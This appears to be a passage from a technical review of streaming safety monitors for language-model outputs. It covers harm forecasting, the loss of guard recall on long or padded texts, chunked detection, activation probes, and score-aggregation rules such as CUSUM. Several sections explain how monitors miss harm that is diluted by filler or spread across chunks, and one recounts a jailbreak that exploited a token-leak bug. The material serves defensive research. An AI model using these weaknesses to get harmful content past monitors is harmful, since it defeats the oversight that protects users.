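This formula copies the final label onto every prefix, the same method that mislabels harmless openings. It makes more sense here because the prediction is the chance that the response will end badly. If one in four training responses with a certain opening ends badly, the copied labels for that opening are one 1 and three 0s, and the prediction with the lowest loss is 0.25, which is a correct forecast. In practice, an opening of more than a few words will rarely occur twice in the training data, so the classifier has only one ending for each and must infer the odds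 from similar texts.

This classifier reads only the output, so it can't judge the prompt instead, as the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 did. (Anthropic's 2026 successor reads the prompt and output together.) One variant uses the highest prediction so far instead of the current one, and Sharma and colleagues found that this improved performance. It matches how the system works, because a later low score can't restore a response that the classifier has already stopped.

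The published results cover the input and output classifiers together. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts on an early version, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. A later version refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. These results don't measure how early the output classifier flagged a response, but one incident suggests that timing mattered. A reported jailbreak that at first looked universal turned out to depend on a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the response.

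StreamGuard, the monitor that Kavumba and colleagues introduced in April 2026, replaces the single known ending with a sample of possible ones. It defines the expected future harm of a prefix as

V(x, y≤t) = E[O(x, y≤t, ỹ)],

where x is the prompt, y≤t is the response up to token t, ỹ is a possible continuation, and O is the score from 0 to 1 that a judge model gives the completed response. E stands for the average over all plausible continuations. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the researchers estimate it from M samples:

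v = (1/M) Σₘ O(x, y≤t, ỹₘ).

StreamGuard used 16 sampled continuations per prefix, four from each of four language models, with a version of Qwen3Guard as the judge. Suppose a user asks how people open locked cars, and the response so far is one sentence about drivers who lose their keys. Twelve of the continuations discuss locksmiths and breakdown services, and the other four explain how to steal a car. If the judge scores those four as 1 and the rest as 0, the prefix gets a target of 4/16 = 0.25. StreamGuard's default threshold is 0.5, so a guard that had learned this target perfectly would let the response continue. If the next sentence is about avoiding attention in a car park, and 13 of 16 new continuations are unsafe, the target rises to 0.81. The guard would then trigger once its score had exceeded the threshold for two tokens in a row.

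The researchers sample continuations only when preparing the training data. In use, StreamGuard estimates future harm directly from the prefix. Sampling makes the training targets much less noisy than copied labels. When the true risk is p and each score is 0 or 1, the standard error of an estimate from M continuations is √(p(1 − p)/M). For a risk of 0.25, that is 0.43 with one continuation and 0.11 with 16.

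Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on the Qwen Team's 813 unsafe responses. They counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. The figures below are for versions with 8 billion parameters.

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard raised on-time alarms for about 22 more responses than its rival. Its false-positive rate was 4.5% on XSTest, a public set that includes harmless responses to alarming-sounding prompts, and its rival's was 4.6%, so StreamGuard's lead didn't come from flagging everything.

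The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only a small Qwen2.5 model, the on-time share dropped to 85.9%. With only a small Llama 3 model, it rose to 93.8%, and the false-positive rate rose to 5.2%. A training target therefore reflects both how dangerous the text is and how the models that wrote the continuations tend to behave. If the monitored model is less likely than those models to continue the text harmfully, the forecast will be too high.

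Forecasting has another drawback that better training can't remove. Even if the forecast probabilities are correct, half of the responses that score exactly 0.5 would have ended harmlessly, so a monitor that stops them all interrupts many users needlessly. With a threshold of 0.9, only one in ten responses scoring right at the threshold would have ended harmlessly, but alarms would come later. Whether it is acceptable to stop a response for what it might become probably depends on the subject. An operator worried about nerve agents may accept many needless interruptions, while one running a homework helper may not.

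*FreoStream* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to summarise the most likely continuation of a prefix. A person can check a summary more easily than a number, but the prompt instructs the model to concentrate on high-probability outcomes. In the locked car example, the summary would presumably describe locksmiths and omit the one-in-four chance of advice for thieves.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sampled forecast but changes what the guard reads. The guard receives the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step, whereas the text shows only the token that the model drew. These probabilities distinguish a model that wrote "Sure" with a probability of 0.55, and might easily have written "Sorry", from one that wrote "Sure" with a probability of 0.99. The researchers took prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens and sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens for each.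 When they repeated the sampling with 128 continuations, the verdict of safe or unsafe changed for 3.6% of prefixes, so 16 seems to be enough.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the share of continuations that were unsafe, so zero is perfect. On one set of prompts to the model Qwen3-8B, ten tokens into the response, ProbGuard scored 0.014 and Qwen3Guard's streaming version scored 0.115. This comparison favours ProbGuard, because the researchers trained it to predict this quantity, while the Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard to recognise harm that is already present. A more informative comparison is with a version of ProbGuard that had the same training but received only the tokens as input, which scored 0.016. On Llama 3 the gap was wider, with the token-only version scoring 0.029 and the full version 0.023. Most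 of ProbGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard seems to come from learning to forecast, and a smaller part from the probabilities it receives in addition to the tokens.

Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop responses after ten tokens. Without a defence, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded on average 54% of the time on one set of harmful requests and 38% on another. With ProbGuard, both figures fell below 1%. Llama Guard 3, the strongest of the other defences overall, reduced them to 3.7% and 1.2%. Every request in this test was harmful, so the comparison doesn't show how many harmless responses the same thresholds would stop. Ten tokens is also shorter than most sentences, so at that point a guard has information about what the user asked for and whether the model has begun to comply, but very little about what the response contains.

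### Harm that builds up slowly

In the librarian's case, a perfect onset detector would fire at the fifth paragraph, when someone reading along already has at least four of the five facts.

Forecasting is in principle the better match for harm that accumulates, because a perfect forecaster could flag a response before the harm is complete. In an invented example, a researcher samples 16 continuations after each of the first five paragraphs, and 1, 2, 5, 11 and finally all 16 of them lead to an actionable profile. A perfect forecaster's estimate would rise from 0.06 to 0.13, 0.31, 0.69 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would fire after the fourth paragraph, before the profile is usable.

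The method works only if the continuations are long enough to reach the harm. ProbGuard's stop at 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words, so a danger that takes ten pages to assemble would not appear in any of them. The judge also has to recognise that the combined details are harmful. If it labels the complete profile safe, all 16 continuations count as harmless after every paragraph, and the guard is trained to treat such text as safe.

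The choice of prompts also matters. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe responses in their data came from those prompts. They would probably have excluded a request for a friendly portrait of a local librarian.

The published timing scores can't show whether any monitor can detect harm that builds up gradually. Kavumba and colleagues note that the marked sentence is the first sentence in 91% of the 813 test responses. Only about 73 responses become unsafe later. A monitor that read only the first sentence could therefore be on time for at least 91% of the set, slightly more than Qwen3Guard's streaming version. An alarm counts as on time at any point before the marked sentence ends, so a monitor that stopped every response at its second token would score close to 100%. StreamGuard's low false-positive rate on XSTest shows that it doesn't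 stop responses indiscriminately, but doesn't show that it can follow a long text.

The training targets are also concentrated at the start of the response. Sampling continuations for every token of a long response takes a lot of compute, so Kavumba and colleagues placed targets more sparsely later on. They also tried much sparser schedules. With a target only at every eighth token after the first, the share of on-time alarms was 93.1%, no worse than before. Dense targets may therefore be unnecessary, although this test could hardly have detected a weakness later in the response, because nine in ten onsets were in the first sentence.

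Several of the datasets also exclude the responses that would be most informative. Li and colleagues kept a harmful response only if the labelling model had found at least one harmful sentence in it, which reduced the number of harmful responses from 14,064 to 12,837. Many of the discarded responses may have been mislabelled, but the filter would also have removed any response that was dangerous as a whole although each sentence looked harmless. In the responses that remained, almost half of the sentences are harmful, which helps to explain how SCM could decide after 18% of the text.

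The Qwen Team removed responses when annotators disagreed about where the harm began, and Fang and colleagues chose their 300 because the unsafe passages were easy to locate. Both choices are reasonable, since nobody can judge an alarm's timing unless people agree on where the harm began. But annotators are most likely to disagree when harm builds up gradually. One might mark the third fact about the librarian, where the purpose of the text becomes hard to miss, and another might mark the fifth.

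The second training set for HaloGuard 2.0 comes closer, because half of its unsafe responses turn harmful partway through. But this is deferred harm, in which a harmful passage follows a harmless one, so a monitor can recognise the harmful passage without using what came before. Lenin and colleagues trained the guard on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For a longer response, it reads one stretch of about that length at the beginning and another at the end, and scores each separately. It never reads the middle of a very long response, and it can't combine a fact from the first page with one from the last.

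## Why detection weakens as text grows longer

A guard model can recognise a dangerous paragraph in isolation but miss it in a long document. Chen and colleagues measured this effect with harmful and harmless samples from 17 publicly available safety test sets. They surrounded each sample with Wikipedia text to bring the total to between 256 and 32,768 words. Some samples were prompts and others were responses. For each response, the guard also received the request that led to it.

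Thirteen guards judged these texts, two of them in both strict and loose mode. With those two in strict mode, average recall fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768 words. The guards differed widely, as shown by this selection of models with 7 to 20 billion parameters that anyone can download.

| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False-positive rate, 256 words | False-positive rate, 32,768 words |
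|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 18.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, generative, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming, strict | 84.6% | 68.7% | 18.4% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
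| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

Performance on short text is a poor guide to performance on long text. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard are less than three points apart at 256 words and almost 69 points apart at 32,768. WildGuard's performance dropped sharply partly because about 40% of its outputs at the longest length weren't valid verdicts and were counted as errors.

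Most of the other guards became more likely to label any text safe as texts grew longer. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard lost 66 points of recall, but its false-positive rate also fell, from 21.5% to 4.8%. A lower threshold for long texts might therefore recover some of the lost recall. Measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate would show how much, but the researchers recorded only each guard's default verdict.

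Much larger models have the same weakness. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to monitor coding agents. The models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless work than when they appeared alone. Training a monitor on such transcripts improved it modestly, but Martin and Roger doubt the gains would carry over to real deployments.

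Monitors can also wrongly suspect harmless behavior. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied agents that make bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors on average gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Changing the score at which a run is flagged can't fix that, because it doesn't change which runs score higher.

### Dilution or length?

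Adding filler makes the text longer and the harmful passage a smaller share of it, and either change might cause a guard to fail. Length itself could be the cause if, for instance, the guard was trained on short texts or can't process so many tokens.

To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues ran a second test without any filler. They repeated each harmful sample until it reached the lengths used in the first test, so a 200-word sample appeared about 160 times in the longest text. Because these texts were harmful from beginning to end, any loss of recall had to come from length. Average recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5%.

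That is a drop of 18 points, compared with 51 points with filler. If the two effects add up, dilution accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. The comparison is imperfect because repetition also puts a copy of the passage at every position in the text, and position also affects detection.

In the test with filler, guards did better when the passage was at either end of a prompt than when it was in the middle, and this gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. For responses, the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and most of the advantage came from passages at the beginning. In long responses, guards did about as badly with a passage at the end as with one in the middle. This is a problem for a monitor that rereads a response as it grows, since the newest passage is always at the end.

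### From attention to verdict

A guard built on a language model classifies text at the last token of its input, just before it writes "safe" or "unsafe". At that point the model combines information from all the earlier tokens, giving each one a weight. These attention weights always add up to 1, so weight given to the filler is unavailable for the harmful passage.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose each token of the harmful passage gets r times as much attention as a token of filler. If the passage has n tokens and the filler has m, the passage's share of the attention is

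r·n / (r·n + m).

With r = 20 and a harmful passage of 200 tokens, the share is 83% when there are 800 tokens of filler and 9% when there are 40,000. The share falls because the longer text has far more filler, even though the guard favours the harmful tokens just as strongly.

Chen and colleagues measured how much attention six guards gave to a harmful passage as the text grew longer. Attention to the passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the text grew 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words. Because attention fell much less than the text grew, the guards were still singling out the passage, but not strongly enough to keep detection from weakening.

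The next step is the margin between the two possible verdicts:

margin = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe),

where ℓ is the score that the model gives to each word before it chooses one. A positive margin produces the verdict "unsafe". As attention to the passage shrank, the average margin narrowed in all six guards. In several of them, many harmful texts ended up below zero, where the verdict flips to "safe". When the researchers repeated the passage instead of adding filler, attention to it rose and the margins didn't shrink in any consistent way.

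Attention, margin and recall also moved together after the researchers statistically removed the effect of length. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, and 0.83 between margin and recall. The researchers say these results are consistent with a causal chain but don't prove one.

An intervention gives stronger evidence. For texts of 8,192 words or more, the researchers hid everything from the guards except the harmful passage and the guards' own instructions. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%, not far below the 79% that the same guards averaged at 256 words. When the guards received an equal amount of random filler instead, they flagged 24.0% of cases, so the improvement came from keeping the passage, not from shortening the text. But because the guards flagged those cases without seeing the harmful passage, some of their flags on the full texts may also have had little to do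 with it.

The researchers also changed the model's attention directly. A language model computes attention in many separate units, called heads, and a small number of them respond much more to harmful passages than to filler. When the researchers increased attention to the harmful passage eightfold in the most selective 5% of heads, recall rose by 6.4 points. Doing the same in randomly chosen heads did not help. The gain was in the predicted direction but small compared with the 22 points gained by hiding the filler, so these heads are probably only part of the explanation.

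### Position, share and wording

The same pattern appears at much shorter lengths. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three general-purpose models numbered lists of sentences and asked which sentences were harmful. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long and mixed harmless sentences with hate speech, offensive language or toxic comments, mostly from social media. The researchers drew 128 random lists for every setting.

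Recall fell as the lists grew. When the researchers added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, both recall and precision fell. The models did best overall when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful. They missed more of the harmful sentences when the share was smaller, and labelled more of the harmless ones as harmful when it was half.

The models were better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at identifying which ones. When Llama 3 judged the hate speech data one sentence at a time, it flagged 71% of the sentences, although only 38% were hate speech. When it judged a list of sentences, the share it flagged was much closer to 38%, but it often chose the wrong ones. A monitor with this weakness might correctly report that a document contains something harmful but send a human reviewer to the wrong page.

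In lists of 1,500 tokens, Llama 3 found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last. It also detected explicit harm, such as an insult or a slur, better than implied harm. Technical instructions can be dangerous without containing any alarming words, so a model may miss them sooner than it misses an insult. The test doesn't cover cumulative harm, though, because even an implied insult is complete in one sentence.

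### How far artificial filler can be trusted

Nearly all of this evidence comes from texts that researchers assembled from unrelated parts. This method keeps the harmful passage the same while changing everything around it, so any difference in recall must come from the surroundings. Naturally written documents differ in too many ways to isolate that effect.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the result depends on Wikipedia. They hid 800 samples in conversations, computer code and Chinese text, and tested six guards.

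| Filler | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% |
| Code | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% |

Recall fell steeply with all three. The topic of the filler mattered less. Recall was two to four points higher when the Wikipedia text covered a subject similar to the harmful passage than when it came from random articles. The researchers suggest that a related topic keeps the guard sensitive to risk.

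Tests with artificial filler can't show how often a guard would miss harm in real long responses. In a real response, the text before a dangerous passage usually leads up to it, and may explain, disguise or prepare it. A pasted passage starts abruptly, which might make it easier to notice or easier to ignore. Most of the long responses in Chen and colleagues' tests are ordinary responses padded with Wikipedia text. The researchers had filtered that text, so false alarms may be more common on ordinary text than in their tests.

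Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025), in *AprielGuard*, used more natural material. They took harmless incident reports, long conversations and documents like those a search tool might give a model, and inserted harmful content while keeping each text coherent. In an incident report, for example, the harmful part could be in a comment or a metadata field. Their test has 282 cases of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, about half of them harmful.

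Their own guard, which has 8 billion parameters, recognised 96% of the cases with unsafe content and raised false alarms on 1%. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it recognised only 78% but raised no false alarms. This is much better than most guards did in Chen and colleagues' test, possibly because the training data included sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. But the researchers tested no other guard on these cases and didn't run short versions of them, so the cases may have been easy.

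It is also unclear whether reasoning helps guards with long texts. In Chen and colleagues' test, guards that reason before answering had recall ranging from 14.6% to 68.9% at 32,768 words.

### Checking a text in chunks

If dilution is the problem, giving the guard less text at a time should help. In chunked detection, the guard classifies each piece of the text separately, and the whole text counts as unsafe if any piece does. A 200-word passage makes up 0.6% of a 32,768-word text, but 78% of a 256-word chunk that contains it.

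Chen and colleagues tried chunks of 64 to 512 words. The table gives averages for six guards.

| Length of text | F1, whole text | F1, 256-word chunks | False-positive rate, 256-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 82.7 | 81.7 | 14.2% |
| 1,024 words | 73.8 | 79.2 | 20.8% |
| 4,096 words | 59.8 | 79.4 | 27.8% |
| 16,384 words | 49.2 | 78.3 | 39.1% |
| 32,768 words | 40.2 | 78.1 | 45.4% |

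Chunking nearly eliminates the fall in F1, but at the longest length the guards flag almost half of the harmless texts. F1 understates this problem because more than half of the test samples are harmful, a far larger share than in real traffic.

False alarms increase with length because longer texts have more chunks. A text of 32,768 words has 128 chunks of 256 words, and a mistake on any one of them is enough to flag the whole text. If mistakes were independent, a false-positive rate of less than 0.4% for each extra chunk would account for the whole increase. Larger chunks leave fewer chances for error. At the longest length, the false-positive rate was 34.9% with 512-word chunks and 75.5% with 64-word chunks.

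The researchers therefore built a system that chooses the chunk size based on the guard, the length of the text, and whether the text is a prompt or a response. The guard first reads the whole text. If it finds nothing, the system looks up the chunk size that gave the best F1 on separate data, which may be no chunking. Average F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0 on the main test. On two sets of padded responses, it rose from 51.8 to 78.5 and from 53.6 to 76.0.

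Most of the gain came from guards that had been doing badly. One of NVIDIA's guards rose from 13.9 to 84.4 on the first set of padded responses, while PolyGuard, already fairly robust, gained nothing on average. The false-positive rate on the main test rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. The system also processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single reading would for the shortest texts, and 2.9 times as many for the longest.

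Chen and colleagues' other remedy keeps the text whole and makes the selective heads focus more sharply on whatever they already attend to most. This needs access to the guard's internals but processes at most about 1.8 times as many tokens, and the false-positive rate on the main test was 21.9%. It also recovers much less performance, with the best setting reaching an F1 of 56.2 at 32,768 words, compared with 78.1 for chunks.

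A boundary between separate chunks can also cut a harmful passage in two. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that uses overlapping windows instead. Its windows are 1,024 tokens long and advance 512 tokens at a time, so any passage of up to 512 tokens fits inside at least one window. But the guard has to read almost all of the text twice.

### Probes trained on short text

Activation probes have the same problem in a simpler form, because a linear probe averages its scores across all tokens. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 5 and each harmless token scores −1. With 100 harmless tokens the average is 2, with 900 it is −0.4, and with a million it is almost −1. The harmful tokens still score 5, but by then they barely affect the average.

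Kramár and colleagues saw this with their cyberattack probes, most of which they had trained only on short prompts. To test the probes on long prompts, they inserted harmful requests into large amounts of code. To measure false alarms, they used harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False-positive rate, long prompts |
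|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. With yⱼ as the processed activation of token j, and q and v as learned vectors, the score from one of its heads is

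Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ).

Every extra token adds to the denominator, so a few hundred thousand tokens of code can outweigh a harmful request even if each code token has a tiny weight. Filler draws attention away in a guard model in the same way.

Training on long prompts solved this problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in processor memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. They then looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

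Their MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. Each head h reports only its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

This probe takes a maximum over tokens, which filler can't dilute, and it missed only 0.4% of the long attacks. But in a million tokens, a single stray high score can cause a false alarm. The version in the table flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

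The rolling attention probe is a compromise that computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. A single odd token has less influence on the score, but a harmful request can still raise it because the request fills a whole stretch. The researchers selected this design for further experiments. An automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, independently produced designs that also use maxima. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. Because the search received feedback from some long prompts, its success is slightly weaker evidence that training on short text is enough.

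Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, but *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) provides some related evidence on responses. It compares ways of using a model's activations to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact. With answers from Mistral-Nemo, taking the maximum beat averaging by 8.1 AUC points when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points when they were limited to 1,024. With a smaller Llama model, the advantage stayed at about one point. These results support the general idea, but they don't show how well a probe for harm would do on long responses, because false statements are a different target from harmful passages.

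### What chunks hide

Splitting a text into chunks and taking maxima are both ways to find its most harmful part. This works for diluted harm, where one part is harmful in itself, but not for cumulative harm, where no single part is. Smaller chunks make cumulative harm even harder to detect.

In the earlier example of the librarian's profile, any five of six facts are enough for someone to follow her. This time the model spreads the facts through a 6,000-word history of her town, in short paragraphs that begin at words 400, 1,400, 2,200, 3,600, 4,400 and 5,700. A second response of the same length gives her address and the hours when she is alone there in a single 100-word paragraph. The table shows what a guard receives when it judges each response in chunks.

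| Chunk size | Number of chunks | First response: most facts in one chunk | Second response: harmful share of a full chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 words | 12 | 1 | 20% |
| 1,024 words | 6 | 1 | 10% |
| 2,048 words | 3 | 2 | 5% |
| 3,000 words | 2 | 3 | 3% |
| 6,000 words | 1 | 6 | 2% |

Splitting the response into small chunks makes the address stand out but separates the six facts. Even when each chunk is half of the response, neither half contains the five facts that make the profile usable. A perfect guard would correctly classify every chunk as harmless, so the system would clear the response. A guard has to read the whole response to see enough of the facts together, but guards are least sensitive when they read the whole text.

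Overlapping the windows doesn't solve this. Windows of 4,096 words that advance 2,048 words at a time would each contain four facts, still one too few. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes attackers who spread out a harmful request so that each region looks safe. It argues that overlapping windows force them to write text that can pass a check of every window, but cumulative harm passes that check by definition.

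Chen and colleagues' system reads the whole text before it turns to chunks, so it could detect harm that arises only when passages are combined. Their test can't show whether that first reading would detect such harm, because every harmful sample was already harmful before they added the filler. For the same reason, separating facts that are harmful only together doesn't lower chunking's scores in the test. An operator who chose a chunk size from these results could make the monitor worse at detecting cumulative harm, and the scores wouldn't show it.

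Probes may have an advantage here. A guard that judges one chunk has no access to the others, but the activations at each token come from a model that has processed everything before it. If the model's internal state at the fifth fact reflects the previous four, even a probe that looks at ten tokens might respond to the combination. Kramár and colleagues' long prompts don't test this either, because each attack contained a complete harmful request. Their rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that became malicious over several turns of a conversation, compared with 3% of requests hidden in code, so a probe that detects hidden passages may still miss harm that develops gradually.

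A guard that works in chunks has no such internal record of the earlier text. To recognise the librarian's profile, it would have to carry information from one chunk to the next, such as a list of the facts it has already found.

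## Adding up weak evidence across a long response

The simplest information a guard can keep from one chunk to the next is a number. For example, it might score each sentence, with positive scores for suspicious sentences and negative scores for ordinary ones. An aggregation rule then turns all the scores so far into a decision to raise an alarm or let the response continue. Different rules catch different patterns of harm, even with the same scores.

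### Six ways to combine scores

In this invented example, an ordinary sentence scores −0.5, a suspicious one 0.5 and a blatantly harmful one 3. The score of sentence t is sₜ.

| Rule | Raises an alarm at sentence t if |
|---|---|
| Maximum | max(s₁, …, sₜ) ≥ 2 |
| Count | at least 5 of s₁, …, sₜ are 0.5 or more |
| Several in a row | min(sₜ₋₂, sₜ₋₁, sₜ) ≥ 0.5 |
| Moving average | (sₜ₋₉ + … + sₜ) / 10 ≥ 0.3 |
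| Exponential average | Eₜ ≥ 0.3, where Eₜ = 0.2sₜ + 0.8Eₜ₋₁ |
| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | Cₜ ≥ 4, where Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ) |

The statistician E. S. Page published CUSUM in 1954 as a method for continuous inspection. It keeps a running total that never falls below zero. Eight suspicious sentences in a row raise the total from 0 to 4, which triggers the alarm at the eighth sentence. The maximum rule never triggers an alarm for these sentences because none scores above 0.5.

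The floor at zero matters when harm starts late. After 50 ordinary sentences, a plain total would be −25 and would need 58 suspicious sentences to reach 4. CUSUM would still be at zero and would need only eight. The last point where CUSUM was at zero is also an estimate of where the suspicious stretch began, which could help a human reviewer.

The next table shows when each rule fires on four patterns, each following a long ordinary passage. Sentence numbers start from the first sentence of the pattern.

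| Rule | One blatant sentence | Eight suspicious sentences in a row | Two suspicious, one ordinary, repeated | Five suspicious, with 40 ordinary between each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1st | Never | Never | Never |
| Count | Never | 5th | 7th | 165th |
| Three in a row | Never | 3rd | Never | Never |
| Moving average | Never | 8th | Never | Never |
| Exponential average | Never | 8th | Never | Never |
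| CUSUM | Never | 8th | 20th | Never |

Lower thresholds would let the two averages catch the third pattern, but the averages would then also fire on shorter bursts of suspicious text. A CUSUM can fire on a weak signal once it has persisted. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) shows one disguised attack in a prompt where averages over 15 tokens never crossed their threshold but a CUSUM crossed its own.

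The fourth pattern resembles the librarian's profile, in which the facts are hundreds of words apart. CUSUM returns to zero after each fact, so only the count detects the pattern. But the count never falls, so mistaken marks add up over a long response. If the guard wrongly marks 1% of harmless sentences as suspicious, independently of one another, five or more marks appear in about 0.3% of harmless 100-sentence responses and 56% of harmless 500-sentence responses.

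Most deployed and published monitors base their decisions on only a few tokens. Li and colleagues' SCM uses a count of four tokens, and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard requires two flags in a row. Lenin and colleagues designed HaloGuard 2.0 to stop a response if one token has an estimated probability of harm of at least 0.975, or if two consecutive tokens reach 0.70. They rejected rules based on long runs or window averages because these can't fire on a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Such answers are rare in most test sets, so missing them hardly affects F1.

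An exponential average can also depend almost entirely on the last few tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested one on their linear probe for cyberattacks, giving half the weight to the current token. A token ten places back then has about a thousandth of the current token's weight, so the rule behaves much like a maximum. It missed 1.7% of long attacks, while the plain average missed nearly all of them. But it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the plain average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a steadier alternative, which takes the highest average over any window of fixed length. Kramár and colleagues' rolling attention probe is a weighted version of this. Anthropic's successor to its Constitutional Classifiers also smooths a probe's scores.

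A monitor can also learn how much to remember. One version of *PGuard* keeps several exponential averages of the model's activations. Each gives the current token a weight of

α = 1 − exp(−1/λ),

where λ sets how many tokens the memory covers. A small network then combines the averages with the current activations. Another version uses a gated recurrent unit, a network that stores a list of numbers and learns how much of it to replace at each token. Both detected harmful responses better than a version that judged each token's activations separately. The activations already reflect the earlier text, so this result suggests that a separate memory adds something even then.

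### More text, more false alarms

If a guard wrongly flags each harmless sentence with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n sentences is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of safe sentences, its chance of flagging a safe response at least once is about 18% over 200 sentences and 63% over 1,000. To keep that chance at 1% over 200 sentences, the guard would need an error rate of about 0.005% per sentence. This is why *SentGuard* reports a streaming false-positive rate, which counts a safe response as a false positive if the guard flags any of its prefixes.

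Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built the whole-response decision into training. Their detector reads a model's activations and estimates a hazard qₜ at each token, roughly the chance that harm appears there if it hasn't appeared already. It combines the hazards into a total risk,

Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ),

which can never fall. A constant hazard of 1% would push the risk past the alarm threshold of 0.5 at the 69th token. Training compares the final risk with the label of the whole response, so the detector has to learn to keep its hazards very low throughout a safe one.

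Garg and colleagues compared their detector with Kelp, which also reads activations, on responses from three models and two datasets. In all six comparisons, Kelp had more false positives when any token could trigger an alarm than when it judged the finished response. On one set of Qwen responses, for example, the rate rose from 2.6% to 7.5%. Garg and colleagues' detector had fewer in five of the six. The two detectors differ in other ways, so the combined risk may not explain the whole difference. The combined risk also did not remove the effect of length. On the S-Eval dataset, both detectors made most of their false positives in the longest fifth of safe responses.

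Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring sentences share a subject and a style. This usually helps the maximum rule. In the example of 200 sentences, the chance of a false alarm can't exceed 20% however the errors are related, and it can be far below the 18% for independent errors if they cluster in a few responses. Clustering harms rules that look for runs. If each harmless sentence independently had a 38% chance of looking suspicious, any given eight in a row would all look suspicious about 0.04% of the time. But a harmless chapter about a burglary might contain eight such sentences in a row because of its subject.

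### What a sequential test guarantees

An ordinary statistical test assumes that someone chose the sample size in advance. A streaming monitor looks at the evidence after every sentence and stops as soon as it looks bad, which gives chance many opportunities to produce an alarm. Sequential tests allow for this. One of them tracks the ratio

Mₜ = P(s₁, …, sₜ | harmful) / P(s₁, …, sₜ | safe),

which measures how much better the scores so far fit a harmful response than a safe one. In a safe response, Mₜ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1 and may rise or fall, but its expected value stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches a high value:

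P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any t | safe) ≤ α.

With an alarm at 20, at most 5% of safe responses will ever trigger one, however long they are.

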